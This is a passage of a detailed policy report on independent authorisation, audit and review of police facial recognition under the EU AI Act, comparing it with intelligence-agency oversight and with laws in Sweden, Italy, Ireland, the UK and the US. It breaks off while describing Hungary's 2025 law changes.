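# Independent oversight of police and security exceptions in AI law: authorisation, audit and whistleblowing

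## Why police AI needs outside oversight, and what intelligence agencies offer as a model

Police forces use face recognition to identify people from pictures of their faces. It is the best-known form of remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other body data with a database. The European Union's AI Act, like some laws elsewhere, restricts RBI and some other uses of artificial intelligence but makes exceptions for the police and the security services. Somebody else has to check that officers stay within those exceptions, because officers are badly placed to check themselves.

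Democracies have faced this problem before with intelligence agencies, which also use intrusive powers out of public view. Since the 1970s they have developed several remedies. A court or commissioner approves surveillance before it starts, auditors examine records afterwards, staff can report wrongdoing through protected channels, and tribunals hear complaints. Each has failed at times, and police forces differ from intelligence agencies in ways that affect which remedies would suit them.

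### How a face search works

A facial recognition search begins with an image, such as a frame from a street camera or a photograph from a witness's phone. The software finds the face and uses a neural network to convert it into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. It then compares this template with a stored set of templates. When police watch a live camera, the stored set comes from a watchlist they drew up for that deployment. When they search recorded images, it usually comes from a large database of custody photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software reports a possible match when the score passes the match threshold, which the police or the supplier sets. An officer then looks at the two pictures and decides whether to act.

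The number of false alerts, meaning reported matches with the wrong person, depends heavily on the threshold. If two different people's faces pass it by chance with probability f, and the police compare P people against N stored faces, they should expect about P × N × f false alerts. With made-up figures of 50,000 passers-by, a watchlist of 10,000 and a probability of one in 100 million, they should expect five. If ten wanted people walk past and the software catches eight, five of the thirteen alerts are wrong.

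If police compare one blurred image with ten million custody photographs, using a looser threshold (one in a million) because a strict one would return nothing, they should expect about ten wrong faces. The right face can appear only if that person is in the database. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more true matches. The probability f also differs between groups of people, so it can be higher for some groups even when the average is low.

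Picture quality matters just as much. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition software on video of people who were not posing. The best algorithm identified 94.4% of passengers at a boarding gate, but at a sports venue the leading algorithms identified between 36% and 87% of people, depending on the camera's position. Software has improved a good deal since then, but a face in a crowd is still harder to identify than one in a passport photograph.

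Real-time remote biometric identification (RBI), which UK police call live facial recognition, checks every face that passes a camera, with no significant delay. Nearly all of these people are not suspected of anything, and an officer nearby can stop someone moments later. In retrospective RBI, the police start from one unknown face in a recorded image and look for a name. UK officers can also photograph a person in the street and search from a mobile device, which they call operator-initiated facial recognition. Retrospective searches are routine. *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, by the trade association techUK, gives the Home Office's count of over 25,000 a month on the Police National Database. The campaign group Liberty, responding to the same consultation, cites reporting by its investigative unit that searches of that database almost doubled from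 their 2023 level.

### Why the ordinary checks are weak

Most police powers affect people who can object. When the police search someone's house, that person knows about it, can ask to see the warrant, and can complain or sue. If the search turns up evidence, a defence lawyer can challenge it at trial.

Face recognition takes much of this away. Someone who walks past a live camera may notice a sign or a police van, but has no way to learn who was on the watchlist or how the software scored their face. Someone whose custody photograph is in a database learns even less. At 25,000 searches a month, the software could compare that photograph with 300,000 strangers in a year without anyone telling the person in it.

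Courts see only a small part of what happens after a search. If there is no match, there is no defendant. A correct match often gives detectives a lead, and once they have collected ordinary evidence, the prosecution may never need to mention the software. If the match is wrong, police may question the person at home and take it no further, so no judge hears about the error.

That leaves the record of which image an officer submitted, why, at what threshold and with what result, and the police hold it. In the UK they also approve their own use of the technology. Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, describes the current authorisation process as internal and proposes adding independent authorisation for some deployments. No outside body has had the right remit either. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner points out in *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework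 around Live Facial Recognition* that the equivalent commissioner for England and Wales has no legal function of overseeing police use of images. The Home Office maintained in its paper *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* that existing law already covers the technology, but conceded that use on a much greater scale needs more specific rules. In November 2026 the department promised new laws and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

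### Fifty years of overseeing intelligence agencies

The United States ran its intelligence agencies for nearly three decades with almost no outside check. A 1949 law exempted the CIA from disclosing its personnel, budget and operations. In the Senate, two small subcommittees handled oversight. They met rarely, usually with only the chair and the CIA director present, and kept no records, according to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026). Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a permanent oversight committee in 1953, but the Senate voted it down in 1956 by 59 to 27. Some of the senators in charge preferred not to know what the CIA was doing. As late as 1976, Barry Goldwater wrote to a colleague that the less they knew about the agency, the better off the country was.

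In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists at home, which its charter forbade. The Senate responded with a select committee under Frank Church of Idaho. According to the Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the committee's staff, 150 people at the peak, worked through 110,000 documents and interviewed some 800 witnesses. They uncovered two programmes, SHAMROCK and MINARET, under which the National Security Agency (NSA) monitored wire communications into and out of the country. They also documented COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert effort to disrupt groups that it considered a threat to the social order, with Martin Luther King among its targets. In its report of April 1976, the committee explained that this had happened because nobody had applied the constitution's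 checks and balances to these agencies. Domestic spying was already against the rules, but no outsider had the right to read the files.

Congress then set up two kinds of outside oversight. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get warrants for wiretapping from a new, secret court.

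Both were operating in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, with that court's approval. Earlier that year, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could not prove that the surveillance had affected them. *Intelligence Oversight in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, a study by Bozhinovski, Chambart and colleagues for the security governance centre DCAF, treats the case as a sign of how hard secrecy makes it for possible victims to bring a case before a judge. People subjected to face recognition face much the same difficulty.

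### The demand for end-to-end safeguards

Snowden's documents also described British programmes, and civil liberties groups took the UK to the European Court of Human Rights, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). They mainly challenged bulk interception, in which the UK's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, copied the traffic on chosen cables and then applied search terms, or "selectors", to decide what its analysts could read. An email address is a "strong" selector because it points to a particular person.

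On 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that the UK's bulk interception regime had violated the right to private life. The judges reasoned that people who do not know about surveillance cannot contest it, so the procedure itself has to protect them. The court had already developed six minimum safeguards for ordinary phone-tapping. Two of these require the law to define the offences that justify a tap and the categories of people whose calls the authorities may intercept, which does not fit an operation that starts before anyone suspects a particular person. The court still let states use bulk interception, on condition that they adopt "end-to-end safeguards" covering the operation from first approval to later review.

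The table lists these requirements beside their nearest equivalents in police face recognition. The equivalents are an analogy, since the judgment covers communications, not cameras.

| Stage | What the court required for bulk interception | Nearest equivalent in police face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at the start | A body independent of the executive approves the purpose, the cables and at least the categories of selectors | The purpose, the place and time or the database, and the categories of people on the watchlist |
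| Choice of individuals | A written reason for each strong selector, which someone else in the agency verifies before use | The reason for adding a face to a watchlist or submitting an image for search |
| Supervision during use | An independent authority checks each stage, using detailed records that the agency must keep | Logs of searches, thresholds, alerts and outcomes |
| Review afterwards | Anyone who suspects interception can go to an independent body that makes binding decisions | A complaints body that does not ask for proof of a scan |

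The UK lost despite having many controls. Officials inside the agency reviewed each warrant application, and a minister then had to find the warrant necessary and proportionate. Analysts wrote a justification for every selector. An independent commissioner inspected the justifications and reported in 2016 that he was impressed by their quality. The court still found serious gaps. The minister who signed the warrants belonged to the executive, and competent inspection afterwards did not make up for the lack of independent approval beforehand. Applications did not have to mention categories of selectors, and nobody verified strong selectors before analysts used them. The minister's certificate, which limited what analysts could read, used phrases as loose as "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

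The judges allowed states to use an approving body other than a court, so long as it is independent of the executive, and accepted that strong safeguards elsewhere can compensate for broad grounds for surveillance. The Netherlands, for instance, has one body that can block surveillance in advance and another that reviews it later. The EU's Court of Justice takes a similar position on prior approval, according to the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023).

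Live face recognition processes everyone to find a few people, which is the feature of bulk interception that troubled the judges most. Police use calls for stricter treatment in one respect, because the cameras scan the state's own public, whom officers can usually investigate in less intrusive ways. Bulk interception mostly concerns communications that cross borders, where a state has few other means of investigation.

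### How far police resemble intelligence agencies

The DCAF study looks at the opposite case, security services that also have police powers, as in France, Sweden and Poland. Its main concern is what spies might do with powers of arrest. In the opening chapter, Dragan Lozancic, a former director of Croatia's security agency, sets out the classic contrast between intelligence and police work. Intelligence work is preventive and secret, and agencies prefer to keep their sources out of court, whereas police work responds to a crime, requires reasonable grounds, and aims at a public conviction.

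Sceptics of the comparison can argue from that contrast that police who have to prove their case in open court already face a test that intelligence agencies avoid. That test can be demanding. The study's chapter on the UK explains that prosecutors must disclose even material they do not rely on if it is "reasonably capable" of undermining their case or helping the defence. A face match that becomes evidence falls under the same duty. On this view, applying a system of secret oversight to policing, which is often overt, would make police work more opaque than it needs to be.

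This argument applies only to policing that ends in a prosecution. A live camera is preventive in Lozancic's sense, since it scans people before anyone has grounds to suspect them. A retrospective search does react to a crime, but the disclosure duty applies only if the search leads to a charge. The UK chapter also gives evidence that intrusive tools are not confined to intelligence agencies. Agencies in most countries now rely largely on commercial surveillance technology that police forces also use, and according to the chapter, police and armed forces have abused human rights in countries with no distinct intelligence service. In London, counter-terrorism police and the intelligence agencies share a headquarters building.

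The comparison with intelligence agencies therefore seems strongest for searches that stay hidden and lead to no trial, and weakest for a signposted deployment whose matches are used as evidence. The AI Act doesn't quite follow this ordering, since it is stricter about real-time use. Both orderings have some merit, because live scanning affects far more people, while retrospective searches are harder for anyone outside the police to notice.

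Scale and organisation also limit how much of the intelligence model the police can adopt. The UK has three main intelligence agencies, while England and Wales alone have 43 territorial police forces, each with its own officers running searches. An intelligence warrant can take several officials days to prepare, which would be impossible for 25,000 searches a month. Secrecy tops the study's list of obstacles to overseeing intelligence, but it is less of an obstacle to overseeing the police. A police overseer could publish deployment figures and error rates that an intelligence commissioner would have to withhold.

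In the study's chapter on parliaments, Teodora Fuior warns that overseers of an agency that can arrest people must examine individual operational decisions as well as general policy, and that most parliamentary committees lack the access and investigators to do so. This warning is quite relevant to the police, since a face match can lead to a stop within minutes. An overseer who sees only annual totals and written policies will miss the decisions that do the harm.

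## What the law allows: the exceptions for police and security services

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and it takes effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices and imposes duties on those who make or use "high-risk" systems. It bans live face recognition by the police, with exceptions, and these rules already apply. It treats searches of recorded images as high-risk, so they fall under looser rules, which do not apply yet.

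### The ban on live identification

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's online copy of the text, gives the ban in Article 5(1)(h). Police may not use real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless they strictly need it for one of three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
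- to find or identify a person suspected of a serious crime, so that the authorities can investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence.

A crime is serious enough for a live search if it appears in a list annexed to the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The list, which includes murder, rape and drug trafficking, is based on the 32 offences in the EU's arrest-warrant rules. Because the test uses the maximum sentence, a suspect who would probably get a few months can still qualify. National penalties also differ, so the same conduct can justify a live search in one country but not in another.

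The exception for terrorism is the loosest because the threat need only be "foreseeable". A government that has had a raised terrorism alert for years could argue that an attack is always foreseeable.

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains how the European Commission interprets the ban in its guidelines. Police cannot avoid it by adding a short delay to the video. A stadium or shopping centre counts as publicly accessible even if it is private property or sells tickets. A shop that scans customers on its own behalf falls outside the ban but under the high-risk rules.

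The exceptions apply only in member states that pass their own law listing the purposes and crimes they accept. A state must send that law to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it. The law may be stricter than the Act, and in a state without one, the ban is total. Ireland has a treaty opt-out from these police rules, and Hungary has passed a law that tests their limits.

### Conditions for each live search

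Before a police force first uses a live system, it must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how and how often the force will use the system, which groups it will affect, how it could harm them, and how staff will supervise it. The force must also register the system in an EU database, although in urgent cases it can do so shortly after first use.

A court or an independent administrative authority whose decision binds the police must then approve each use in advance. The police submit a reasoned request, and the authority may agree only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the search is necessary and proportionate. It must limit the search to the time, area and people strictly required. It must also weigh the harm that might follow without the system against the effects on everyone the cameras would scan. The Future of Privacy Forum notes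 that the Commission intended this "double assessment" of the system and of each use.

In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The guidelines limit this to cases where getting approval beforehand is objectively impossible. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

Article 5(2) allows live searches "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The guidelines relax this for terrorist attacks, where the police may not know whom they are looking for. Searching for one person greatly reduces false alerts. At a threshold where a watchlist of 10,000 faces produces about five false alerts among 50,000 passers-by, a search for one person produces about one in every 2,000 such deployments. The police could loosen the match threshold to miss fewer real targets. But the cameras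 scan the same 50,000 people however many faces are on the watchlist, so the rule does little for the privacy of passers-by. The text also doesn't forbid police from obtaining several approvals for the same cameras, which would increase the number of false alerts again.

The police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, based solely on a software match. According to the guidelines, two trained people must separately confirm the match.

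For each use, the police must notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act in that country. The notice leaves out sensitive operational data. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, using a template that includes how many requests courts or other authorities decided, and the results. Article 5(7) then requires the Commission to publish an annual report with aggregated figures. These figures could show that an authority never refuses a request, but the decision counts alone would not show how many alerts were wrong. Sweden's law took effect only in July 2026, so its figures cannot appear before a report that covers that year.

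These conditions do not apply when an officer checks the identity of someone in front of them. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, police do not need prior authorisation under the Act to use databases to identify someone who refuses or is unable to give their name. That seems to cover much of what UK police call operator-initiated facial recognition.

### Searches of recorded images

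Article 26(10) governs retrospective RBI, which the Act calls "post" remote biometric identification. When police use it in an investigation to search for a person suspected or convicted of a crime, they must ask a court or an administrative authority for approval beforehand or within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that search. The administrative authority's decision must be binding and open to review by a court, but unlike Article 5(3), Article 26(10) does not require the authority to be independent.

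The police need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect, provided that they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception is wide because most retrospective searches are for initial identification, as when detectives search custody photographs to name a robbery suspect filmed by a shop's camera. The police need approval mainly when they already know whom they want and search, for example, a month of railway station video for every appearance of that person's face.

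That kind of search arguably needs stricter safeguards because it can reconstruct a person's movements. However, the police are most likely to identify the wrong person when they put a name to an unknown face, and the Act requires no outside approval for that step.

Article 26(10) also sets limits that apply whether or not the police need approval. The police may not run untargeted searches, with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. They must record each use in the police file, show the record to regulators on request, and send them annual reports.

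Public bodies must normally register their high-risk systems in an EU database that anyone can search. For police, migration and border control, Article 49(4) puts the entries in a secure section, with fewer details, that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. So a defence lawyer cannot use the register to find out which face recognition product a police force uses.

### Which duties apply now

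The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus", amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators were late. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. The 48-hour rule and the other limits on retrospective searches are in Article 26, which is part of Section 3, so they do not apply yet.

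The ban on live identification and its conditions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus did not change them. Article 5 already requires an impact assessment for live systems, although the general duty in Article 27 does not yet apply. The legal basis for the two-person check is less secure. The guidelines link it to Article 14, which is postponed until December 2027, so until then the check seems to depend on the Commission's reading of Article 5.

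Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recital extends this grace period to later copies of a model if one unit was lawfully on the market in time. A police force could apparently buy a retrospective search product in 2028, in a version first sold in 2027, and not have to follow the 48-hour rule until August 2030.

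In the meantime, the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement still allows police to process biometric data to identify people only where it is strictly necessary and national law permits it. Unlike the AI Act, the directive does not require outside approval for individual searches.

The Omnibus also changed how equality bodies and other defenders of fundamental rights obtain documents under the Act. They now request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the police or the supplier where necessary. The rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

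### Crime prediction and biometric sorting

Two other bans in Article 5 leave room for the police, with far fewer conditions.

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. Because of the word "solely", a supplier whose tool combines a personal profile with other evidence can argue that the ban does not apply, and the Act does not specify how much other evidence is enough.

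Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation or certain other traits. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The recitals give the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. If the exemption covers only sorting of this kind, police may filter photographs for red-haired men. Read literally, the quoted phrase could also let them sort faces by apparent ethnicity, which is close to what the ban is meant to prevent. The narrower reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the wording does not settle the question.

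The Act requires neither prior approval nor notice to regulators for either exception, since Article 5(2) to (7) covers only live identification. An officer who relies on one of them is the first to judge whether it applies, and there may be no later review. Police get no exception from the ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage.

### How governments have used the room they have

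The table compares the EU minimum with two member states that have legislated for live use, and with the UK and the United States, where the AI Act does not govern the police.

| | Legal basis | Who approves a live search | Limits on live searches | Searches of recorded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU minimum | Article 5, once a state passes its own law | A court or independent authority; in emergencies, police must ask within 24 hours | Three purposes, normally one target, limited time and area | Article 26(10), from December 2027 at the earliest |
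| Sweden | Act in force since 1 July 2026 | A court for investigations; a prosecutor for prevention and for finding convicted people | One named person per permit, for up to a month | Outside the 2026 Act |
| Italy | Decree approved in August 2026 | A prosecutor and a judge | No permanent biometric archive | The decree narrows use after a crime |
| England and Wales | Common law, data protection, human rights and equality law | The police themselves | National guidance and each force's policy | The police themselves |
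| United States | No general federal statute; state and city rules | Depends on the place | From outright bans to none | Depends on the place |

Sweden's law on real-time facial recognition for law enforcement, *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), sets out the conditions in full and is stricter than the EU minimum in some places. Police may use the technology to search for a missing person only if they suspect that the person is the victim of a crime. To use it to prevent a crime, they must be looking for a particular person who poses an imminent risk. Every permit must state the person, purpose, period and area, and give reasons.

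The Swedish act also closes a gap in the emergency rule. Police who start a search without a permit and finish before anyone has ruled on it could argue that there is nothing left to authorise. In Sweden a prosecutor or court must still examine whether the search was justified, and if it was not, the police must delete the data.

In Sweden, courts approve live facial recognition searches in criminal investigations, while prosecutors approve those meant to prevent or detect crime, or to find someone who has to serve a sentence. In *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, the parliament's justice committee (Justitieutskottet) gives the government's reasons for having prosecutors approve the second group. Prosecutors already approve comparable police methods, such as DNA-based genealogy, and are on call for quick decisions. Ordinary courts have little experience of intelligence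 work. The government also regards prosecutors as independent of the police.

Each of these arguments is reasonable on its own, but preventive searches end up with the weakest protection at each stage. No judge sees the request, and nobody can appeal against the prosecutor's decision. The law also does not require the person found to be notified, because the government feared that this would defeat the purpose of intelligence work.

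Even when a Swedish court decides whether to permit face recognition, nobody argues against the permit. Courts considering secret wiretaps normally appoint a public representative, a lawyer who speaks for privacy. The government left this out for face recognition, arguing that the software only processes camera footage that police already have and reveals nothing about the content of conversations. The committee agreed. The argument seems weak, since footage of a crowd doesn't tell the police who was in it until the software compares the faces, and the AI Act's recitals describe live identification as "particularly intrusive". The prosecutor can appeal if the court refuses a permit, and the government hopes these appeals will help develop case law. But with nobody there to challenge the permits that are granted, higher courts will mostly review refusals.

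People whom the police identify or locate during a criminal investigation receive a notice once it can no longer harm the case. An ordinance in Svensk författningssamling (2026) requires the prosecutor to state the purpose, period and area of the search. If secrecy prevents notice after 18 months, the prosecutor makes a final decision, and the person may never be notified. Passers-by whom the software scanned without a match receive no notice.

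Sweden has postponed the EU requirement to register facial recognition systems. That duty is in a separate act, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2026:806) om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning* (2026), which takes effect on a date the government will choose. The government planned to require police to report every use to the data protection authority, so that duty should apply from the start. The facial recognition law covers the Security Service only for police work unrelated to national security.

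Among the opposition parties, the Centre Party wanted parliament to reject the bill, while the Left Party and the Greens asked for stronger authorisation and an expiry date. The majority rejected these proposals, and the government expects to start a review about three years after the law took effect. Gräsberg (2026) wrote in August, in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, that police would be using the system in Malmö by the autumn.

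Italy moved faster and met more opposition. In late July 2026, Brussels responded to the government's draft decree by publicly warning that using AI to monitor citizens would break the AI Act, according to Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, two parties in the governing coalition, also disagreed over the draft. The cabinet approved an amended version on 4 August, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported that the changes included review by both a prosecutor and a judge, and deletion of images after seven days. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, also reports a stronger role for the data protection authority,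 but describes the basic scheme as unchanged.

By 1 October, two months after the warning, Italy had switched on real-time facial recognition, according to McConvey (2026) in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*. The Commission's intervention seems to have added safeguards to the decree without delaying it much.

Germany divides policing between the federation and its sixteen states, so the Federal Police and the state forces need separate legal powers. Hesse changed its state police law, and police in Frankfurt began live searches around the main railway station in July 2025.

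### Britain and the United States

In England and Wales no statute deals specifically with police face recognition. Forces rely on their common-law power to prevent and detect crime, within the limits of data protection, human rights and equality law. The leading case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two deployments in Cardiff, one in a shopping street in December 2017 and one near a protest in March 2018. The police had used watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Under the Swedish law, the police would need a separate permit for each person on those lists.

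The High Court ruled for the police in 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in August 2020 on three grounds. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that the deployments respected the right to private life. The force had also never taken the reasonable steps its equality duty required to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential.

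The court accepted that published policies could supply the missing limits, and did not demand an act of parliament. It also rejected Bridges's argument that the deployments were disproportionate, and did not ban the technology. National police guidance followed in 2022. The judgment requires rules on who may go on a watchlist and where the technology may be used but, unlike the EU approach, lets the police write those rules and approve their own deployments. The Home Office plan for legislation and a watchdog would change who writes the rules, and perhaps who approves deployments.

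The United States has no general federal statute on police face recognition, so the rules depend on where the search takes place. In 2019, San Francisco banned its city agencies, including the police, from using the technology, and other cities followed. Maine adopted a near-total ban on government use in 2021, but its police may ask the state's vehicle licensing bureau or the FBI to run a search when they have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person committed a serious crime.

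Washington State's 2020 face recognition law comes closest to the AI Act. It requires the state's agencies to get a warrant for ongoing surveillance or real-time identification, except in emergencies or under a court order to find a missing person. In 2021, Virginia banned local police from using face recognition without the legislature's approval. A year later it allowed them to use it again for specified purposes, with a minimum accuracy score in federal tests. A city ban binds only that city's agencies, so a neighbouring force or a federal agency can search for the same face under its own rules.

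## Uses that fall outside the safeguards

An oversight body can review only uses within its legal remit. If police can describe a search as national security work, as something other than identification, as a search of recorded images or as a tip from somebody else, the judge or regulator who would otherwise have checked it may never see it.

### The national-security exemption

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the AI Act when a state uses them "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not the agency, so a police counter-terrorism unit can rely on it, but an intelligence agency helping to solve a burglary cannot.

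The Act does not say who decides whether a task counts as national security. The police force or ministry that wants to use the system therefore decides first, and if it decides that the task counts, it need not tell a regulator. A court would normally consider the question only if someone learned of the use and sued.

A Hungarian spyware case gives an idea of what an overseer can do once a government has labelled surveillance a matter of national security. In 2021 journalists revealed that Pegasus, a program that takes over a phone, had infected the phones of Hungarian reporters. In January 2022 the country's data protection authority concluded that the surveillance it examined was lawful and had national-security grounds. It did not publish the reasons for choosing any particular target.

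The EU's Court of Justice has been less deferential. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), several governments argued that laws ordering telecoms companies to keep customers' data were outside EU law because they served national security. The court held that a state does not escape EU law merely by acting for that purpose. It described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. In 2022, in a case that a convicted murderer brought against Ireland's police commissioner, the court refused to equate even particularly serious crime with a threat to national security. That judgment would count against a government that classified a murder inquiry as a national security matter.

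It is less clear that these rulings would bring a counter-terrorism search under the AI Act, because they concerned duties that states imposed on private companies. In *La Quadrature du Net* the court left surveillance by the state itself largely to national law, subject to the EU's data protection rules for police, and a force running face recognition on its own cameras looks more like that. Statewatch, which monitors policing in Europe, argues in *Automating Authority* that the exemption appears to clash with the court's case law, and predicts a good deal of litigation. The clash seems real where a government applies the exemption to ordinary crime, but doubtful where the threat is an actual terrorist plot.

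The word "exclusively" in the Act's national security exemption gives some protection. Under the recitals, a system that police use for both national security and ordinary crime has to comply with the Act. But the exemption applies "in so far as" the use is for national security, so police could still argue that counter-terrorism searches on a shared system need no approval.

Legislators could close most of this gap by requiring approval before police can label an operation as national security. The law would use the Court of Justice's definition of national security and require a written certificate for each operation, which a security-cleared judge or commissioner could refuse. Any search without a certificate would fall under the ordinary rules. Police would have to show an outsider their intelligence, some of which may come from foreign agencies that object to sharing it. They could also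 no longer apply the label after the event. Police should need few certificates if they use the exemption only as intended.

### Ireland's "biometric analysis"

Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, enacted the *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* on 16 July 2026, to take effect when the justice minister orders it. The Garda Síochána is the national police force and also the country's domestic security service. The Act lets its staff carry out "biometric analysis" of recorded material that they obtain in an investigation. They may use software to

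- recognise and categorise people in general by their physical or behavioural features;
- find other appearances of a particular person whose identity they do not know;
- find appearances of a particular person whom they have identified, "including for the purpose of localising" that person.

The Act then excludes "biometric identification" from this power, and defines it as comparison with a database of "one or more named individuals". The AI Act's definition refers to a database of individuals but does not require their names. McLaughlin (2025), in *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*, a parliamentary library briefing for members, noted that the government's 2023 draft had used the AI Act's term. She concluded that the new term made it uncertain how the AI Act would classify the technology, and so which duties would apply.

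The minister, Jim O'Callaghan, told the upper house that identification checks a face against a database, whereas analysis is "a means of filtering or sorting information" to speed up an investigation. Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use* reports this as a reply to Alice-Mary Higgins, an independent senator, who had called the term a way to "sidestep" European law. O'Callaghan also pointed out that the AI Act applies directly, whatever the Irish parliament does. But when he introduced the bill in December 2025, he described the power as what people generally call facial recognition technology, according to an extract from the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025).

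The government has a strong case for the power itself. In *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures government approval to publish legislation*, it explains that teams of officers can spend months going through CCTV footage, and that software would save thousands of hours and spare staff from viewing large quantities of child abuse images. A trained member of staff reviews the results, and a High Court judge, who reports each year to the prime minister, can inspect the records.

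In *Garda AI bill lacks legal clarity and threatens fundamental rights*, Costello, a law lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, and Cronin of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) object that the "named individuals" condition does not exist in EU law. They add that the Act does not define "localising", which could mean finding someone in one afternoon's footage or following their movements for months.

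The minister's distinction is most convincing for the second power, because software that links two pictures of the same unknown man does not identify him. It is much less convincing for the third. When police search footage for a known suspect's face, each match identifies a figure in the video as the suspect. Article 26(10) of the AI Act requires outside approval for such searches, but the Irish Act does not. Biometric Update's *Irish Justice Minister wants real-time FRT, gait biometrics in police investigative toolkit* had reported in 2025 that searches would follow judicial authorisation.

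The critics rely on Article 26(10), but Ireland's treaty opt-out covers that article as well as the ban on live identification, except where Ireland has joined the EU police cooperation rules concerned. The definition still matters for the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, such as keeping logs, which will bind Ireland from December 2027.

When the lower house passed the bill on 13 May 2026, the power covered three purposes: arrestable offences (those with a possible sentence of five years or more), state security and missing persons. The upper house then added a fourth, cooperation with other law enforcement agencies, which the Act defines as police forces or similar authorities outside Ireland. For this purpose any criminal offence is enough, and police may also search for someone who threatens the security of another state.

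*Ireland's Biometric Laundromat* (2026), from The Gist, a newsletter critical of the law, argues that any European force wanting to avoid a judge could now send its footage to Dublin. The wording does seem to allow this, since the foreign force would not run the search and the Irish police would need no approval. But the Act limits analysis to material that the Garda obtain "in the course of the relevant investigation", and a court could decide that a request merely to process another force's video does not meet that condition. Joint investigations into trafficking, for example, would easily meet it and are a good reason to have some power of this kind.

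A definition based on what the software does would remove the incentive to rename it. It would cover any automated comparison of faces or other body data to find or link a particular person, whether or not the police know the person's name. For foreign requests, the law could require the stricter of the two countries' rules and a copy of the approval from the requesting country, though urgent requests would then take longer. The definition would burden large CCTV inquiries, where detectives would need permission to automate work they now do by eye. One approval could cover all the footage in a case, and sorting seized abuse images could remain exempt, so police would still save most of the promised hours.

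### Hungary and the meaning of "real-time"

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament changed three laws within 24 hours. It banned assemblies that break the country's prohibition on "depicting or promoting homosexuality" to children, which in effect meant Budapest Pride, and made attending one a minor offence punishable by a fine. It also let the authorities use face recognition to identify unknown suspects in every minor offence. Previously they could do so only for minor offences that carried a custodial sentence.

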